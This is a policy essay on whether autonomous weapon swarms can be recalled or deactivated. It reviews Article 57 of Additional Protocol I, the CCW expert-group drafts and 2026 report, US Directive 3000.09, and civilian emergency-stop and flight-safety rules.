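Scharre's comparison of HARM and Harpy is useful because both weapons attack the same kind of target. If both had the same flaw and mistook a friendly radar for an enemy one, the Harpy would be more likely to find a wrong target, because it has more time and a larger area to search. Suppose a friendly or civilian radar starts up in the area at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that one appears is about 4% during the HARM's flight and about 71% during the Harpy's two and a half hours. Scharre adds that it may not be possible to recall a Harpy in the air.

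A Harpy drone can hit only one wrong target, because it destroys itself in the attack. A reusable drone with several missiles could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out, and a group of drones could hit more. A machine gun also fires many bullets that nobody can recall, but it stops within moments of the gunner releasing the trigger, and the gunner can usually see where it is pointing.

A swarm's predictability is harder to measure. The War Zone describes how planners give a cruise missile a specific target and location, and the missile can abandon the attack if what it finds does not match. Swarm units that adapt to each other may behave in ways their planners did not foresee. In December 2020 the US military's Golden Horde programme tested two cooperating weapons that could choose only from programmed tactics, and Verbruggen reports that they hit the wrong target. One failure in an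 early test is weak evidence of how often mature systems would fail, but this one involved only two weapons and a deliberately simplified mission.

A swarm that cannot be recalled is not always worse than a missile, since a missile may also have no receiver for a stop order. But that is a weak defence of a swarm that has two hours to search a town and choose its own targets.

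## What the law requires about stopping

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does. They must also do so if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule applies to any weapon and does not mention radio links, timers or swarms.

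The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the Protocol. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, concluded in a 2005 study that a similar duty binds all sides in a war under customary law. Customary law arises from what states consistently do and accept as binding. In the ICRC's wording, each side must do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack.

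The word "feasible" in the customary duty could matter after a partial halt. Suppose an operator learns that 18 drones are heading for a school and sends a stop order by every available route, but two drones miss it. The operator has probably met the customary duty. Article 57(2)(b) doesn't limit the duty to what is feasible, though, and the two drones are still attacking. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that the duty falls only on people with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel, which would protect this operator too.

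### Whether the attacker needs a working link

Article 57 cannot require every weapon to have a working link until impact, because it does not ban artillery, and a shell cannot be recalled once fired. But a swarm may search for hours, and an operator without a link may never learn that anything has changed. The duty to stop an attack begins only when a problem "becomes apparent", so it seems to require the least of attackers who have the least information.

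Article 57 also requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons, which makes this less of a loophole. A commander who chooses a swarm without receivers when one with receivers is available may therefore break the law before launch.

States argued about this in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September 2026, at the last session of an expert group on autonomous weapons. The group worked under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The chair had proposed that people could control a weapon directly or indirectly, provided they determined from its anticipated effects that its use would be lawful.

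Norway objected that the chair's wording made a decision before activation sound sufficient in every case, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It argued that the duty of constant care requires attackers to reassess as circumstances change, and that they must remain able to act on the result. Pakistan added that, under this wording, a commander could meet the requirement by making a forecast in good faith, even with no means of restraining the weapon afterwards.

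Ireland had proposed wording under which people would keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that people cannot intervene meaningfully when an air-defence system has only seconds to stop an incoming missile. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, and that an autonomous weapon's software may still be able to abort after a person no longer can. Israel argued that people can also exercise judgement when they design a weapon, set its operating limits and plan its mission.

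Singapore's example is convincing for air defence but not for a swarm that spends two hours looking for targets. Finland is right about the last seconds of an attack, but software can abort only for reasons its designers anticipated, and weighing civilian harm against military advantage is much harder to program than recognising a red cross on a roof. Norway said attackers need to be able to apply a judgement whenever the law requires one, but denied that it was asking for constant direct control. This doesn't resolve the difficult case in which a jammer has cut the link at that moment.

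The ICRC took a position between these, telling the meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Limits set before launch can therefore meet this requirement if they are tight enough for the commander's judgement to stay valid until the weapon stops.

How long a judgement stays valid depends on the place. Suppose civilians enter a target area at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that someone arrives after launch is about 8% for a ten-minute attack and 63% for a two-hour one. Over open sea, where almost nothing changes, a time limit might replace a communications link without much added risk. Searching a town for two hours without a link would be very hard to reconcile with Article 57, even if each drone worked as intended.

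### A timer in place of a recall

The expert group, the GGE on LAWS, had been working on a more specific rule. Section III, paragraph 7 of its *Rolling text* (draft of 18 December 2025) lists measures by which states "should ensure" human judgement and control. Under measure D, states should ensure that people can deactivate autonomous weapons "in a timely manner" and/or that the weapons contain mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

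The "and/or" allows a weapon to meet the measure in any of three ways.

| Design | Can the operator deactivate it in time? | Does it end its activity automatically? | Does it meet measure D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver and timer | Yes, while the link works | Yes | Yes |
| Receiver only | Yes, while the link works | No | Yes |
| Two-hour timer only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | No | No | No |

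A swarm whose only means of stopping is a two-hour timer would satisfy measure D, even if its operator discovered a mistake in the first minute and could do nothing for the next 119. The phrase "in a timely manner" applies only to deactivation, so the measure does not limit how long a timer may run. Measure B partly fills this gap by mentioning limits on duration, area, types of target and the number of engagements, but it contains no figures, and states would choose their own.

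The "or" is defensible. A small weapon that is active for 20 seconds gains little from a receiver, because its operator could hardly use it in time. A timer also still works under jamming, which makes a receiver useless. The case is much weaker for a weapon that searches for hours, where a receiver and a timer protect against different failures. The drafters could have required both for weapons that fly longer than a certain time. They could also have set a reliability standard for the automatic mechanism, which seems worthwhile because self-destructing mines may have performed much worse in the field than in tests.

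Measure D is also hard to apply to a swarm. The draft describes an autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons" and other components, so 100 cooperating drones could count as one system or as 100. If they are one system, the draft does not establish whether an operator who has stopped 98 of them has deactivated it. The same ambiguity affects the limit on engagements, since a limit of five allows five strikes if the swarm is one system but 500 if each drone is a separate system.

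None of this was binding. The list of measures was not exhaustive, the group used "should" instead of "must", and it had agreed that no single item would have consensus until all of them did.

### The September report

The suggestions that the chair circulated in August covered deactivation in paragraph 38(d) and kept the phrase "in a timely manner". The United States objected to the phrase because the laws of war set no general time limit on how long a weapon may operate. It proposed "measures to the extent feasible" to neutralise or deactivate a weapon once it no longer served the military purpose for which it was activated.

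The United States based this wording on Article 6(3) of Amended Protocol II, the weaker of two rules on scattered mines in that treaty. Article 6(3) covers mines other than anti-personnel ones, such as anti-vehicle mines. The rule for anti-personnel mines sets the stricter limits of 10% and 0.1% described earlier, without the words "to the extent feasible".

The American wording would also do little about mistakes during a mission. If a swarm sent to destroy troop carriers starts attacking school buses, its military purpose has not ended, so the measure would not yet apply. The United States covered this case in a separate proposal for measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, again "to the extent feasible". Separating the two improves on the December draft in one respect, because a two-hour timer could not satisfy a requirement to be able to cancel an engagement.

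The duty to cancel an attack extends only to what is feasible. Leaving out the receiver makes cancelling infeasible, so a designer can reduce the duty by omitting equipment. Judging feasibility when the weapon is designed or bought would solve this, because at that stage it is nearly always feasible to fit a receiver to a drone that already has a radio.

Other delegations took different positions. China wanted developers to include deactivation and self-destruction "as needed", and noted that some small weapons already deactivate when they lose their connection. This would make automatic deactivation on loss of connection an acceptable substitute for a stop order. The United Arab Emirates supported timely deactivation, while Sri Lanka argued that it requires real-time control. The ICRC wanted all the measures in the list to be compulsory, with details that could vary by case.

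The delegations also disagreed about limiting the number of engagements, a limit the chair had removed from the list. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted it back, and Denmark welcomed the deletion. Norway described it as a limit on how many engagements a weapon may carry out before someone reauthorises it. This is close to a permission that expires after a number of strikes instead of a number of seconds.

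The group adopted its final report by consensus. The chair gave the date as Friday 4 September, while Human Rights Watch said the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. Both can be right, because the chair had asked delegations to "stop the clock" that evening. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

The deactivation measure probably survived. The United Nations transcript of 3 September shows that when the chair presented a revised draft, he said he had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters, but did not mention removing deactivation. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that he later told delegates preparing for the November conference that the adopted elements included measures for exercising control. Human Rights Watch's list of what Russia, the United States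 and others had weakened does not include deactivation either, though it covers only the main changes.

The paragraph number, 36(e), is also an inference. By 3 September, the measures were in paragraph 37, and the chair had split one of them in two. A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye referred to the rule on changing mission parameters as 36(d), according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting. Deactivation came directly after that rule in earlier drafts, so it would be 36(e) if it was kept and the order stayed the same. Only the adopted report can show whether the final wording includes "and/or", "in a timely manner" or "to the extent feasible", which affect how much the measure requires.

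Some confirmed changes also affect stopping. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version removed references to design and development, and to predictability and reliability. Designers decide whether a drone has a receiver, so a text that covers only use applies after that decision has been made. Predictability matters most for weapons without a communications link, because a commander who relies on limits fixed before launch must know what the swarm will do within them. The chair's summary points to a partial replacement, a requirement that people be able to understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

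Türkiye stated for the record that the report creates no new legal obligations and does not require constant direct human control. A state that ignores the deactivation measure, whatever it now contains, breaks the law only if it also breaks an existing rule such as Article 57.

### Two more years

The report went to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026. The conference gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol, Anews reports. Participants settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. At the end of 2026, there was therefore no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons and no deadline for adopting one.

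The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. It wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. Its August *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had also proposed limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

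Both proposals would make the ability to recall a weapon less important. A warship will almost certainly still be a military target when the weapon arrives. The ICRC contrasts this with a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily but returns to carrying passengers before the strike. People can change status even faster, by surrendering or being wounded. If a swarm may attack only tanks and warships, its operator should have to cancel attacks less often, although civilians can still walk up to a tank.

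Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Austria had warned in September that another mandate limited to discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the November outcome "watered-down".

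Many states support a treaty, but the number depends on the proposal. In September, 76 states backed negotiations under the Convention, including 70 of its 128 parties (about 55%). By November, around 100 states supported adopting binding rules within a fairly short time. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. These majorities were not enough in Geneva, because the Convention works by consensus and a single party can block a decision.

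Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It called human control important but wanted each state to choose its own methods. The United States also opposes new binding rules and argues that existing law is enough, according to a March 2026 Reuters report in ThePrint. In the September debate, it said existing law always requires a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. It did not count deactivation or intervention among these requirements, because they are sometimes not feasible.

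Existing law is certainly enough to condemn an operator who sees a swarm attacking a school, can stop it and does nothing. It gives an engineer much less guidance on whether the swarm must have receivers, because governments that accept the relevant principles disagree about whether limits fixed before launch are sufficient. A treaty could settle that question, or it could repeat the "and/or" wording and leave it open.

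### American policy

The January 2023 edition of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. A swarm that has lost its link can therefore comply by stopping itself, but not by continuing past its limits. The directive is stricter than measure D in one respect, because it ties the automatic stop to the commander's intentions and not just to a timer.

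The directive also requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a system's functions. Weapons that use AI must follow the department's 2020 ethical principles, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Together, these provisions come closer to requiring both a stop order and an automatic limit. But they don't set a maximum stop latency or the share of units that must stop, and they include no test for a swarm that has split into two groups. They are internal policy, which the department can change without the agreement of Congress or other countries.

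The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. It covers military AI in general and is not legally binding. Under the first version, states should build systems so that people can disengage or deactivate them if they show unintended behaviour. Under the November 2023 version, states should instead adopt appropriate safeguards against failures, and disengaging or deactivating a system is one example of how to respond. A state could therefore endorse the later version, choose a different safeguard and field a swarm that nobody can recall.

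Both documents focus on unintended behaviour, but Article 57 also applies when a swarm behaves as its designers intended. For example, an attack may have to stop if an ambulance drives into the target area.

### Emergency stops for civilian machines

Civilian rules are more demanding in some respects. Under the European Union's Machinery Directive, which a new regulation is due to replace in January 2027, most machines need an emergency stop that ends the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. Cutting the power therefore does not comply if it makes the machine more dangerous.

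The directive also requires that machines designed to work together have stop controls that can stop all related equipment whose continued operation could be dangerous. The drafters probably had production lines in mind, but the wording also fits 200 warehouse robots that share work. If one robot traps a worker, a colleague who presses the emergency stop should not have to stop the other 199 separately. The directive does not apply to weapons.

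The new regulation adds a requirement that, where relevant, a supervisor must be able to stop autonomous mobile machines remotely or move them to a safe position. It applies to each machine individually, so for a swarm it would have to work alongside the rule on groups. Neither rule specifies how a supervisor should confirm that every robot has stopped.

Aviation rules mostly deal with one aircraft at a time. Under the ordinary rules for small drones in the United States, a person needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration to fly more than one at once. The conditions for a light show therefore come largely from its operator's waiver, and there is no general standard for halting 500 drones.

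When a failed rocket launch could endanger enough people, American rules require the onboard part of the rocket's flight safety system to have a design reliability of 99.9%, which its makers must support at a 95% confidence level. That is demanding for one rocket, but if each of 100 drones had a termination system that met the standard exactly, and failures were independent, the chance that all 100 would work would be 0.999^100, or about 90%. A standard for swarms would need to set the reliability for the whole group. For a 99.9% chance of stopping all 100 drones, each drone's system could fail only about once in 100,000 attempts.
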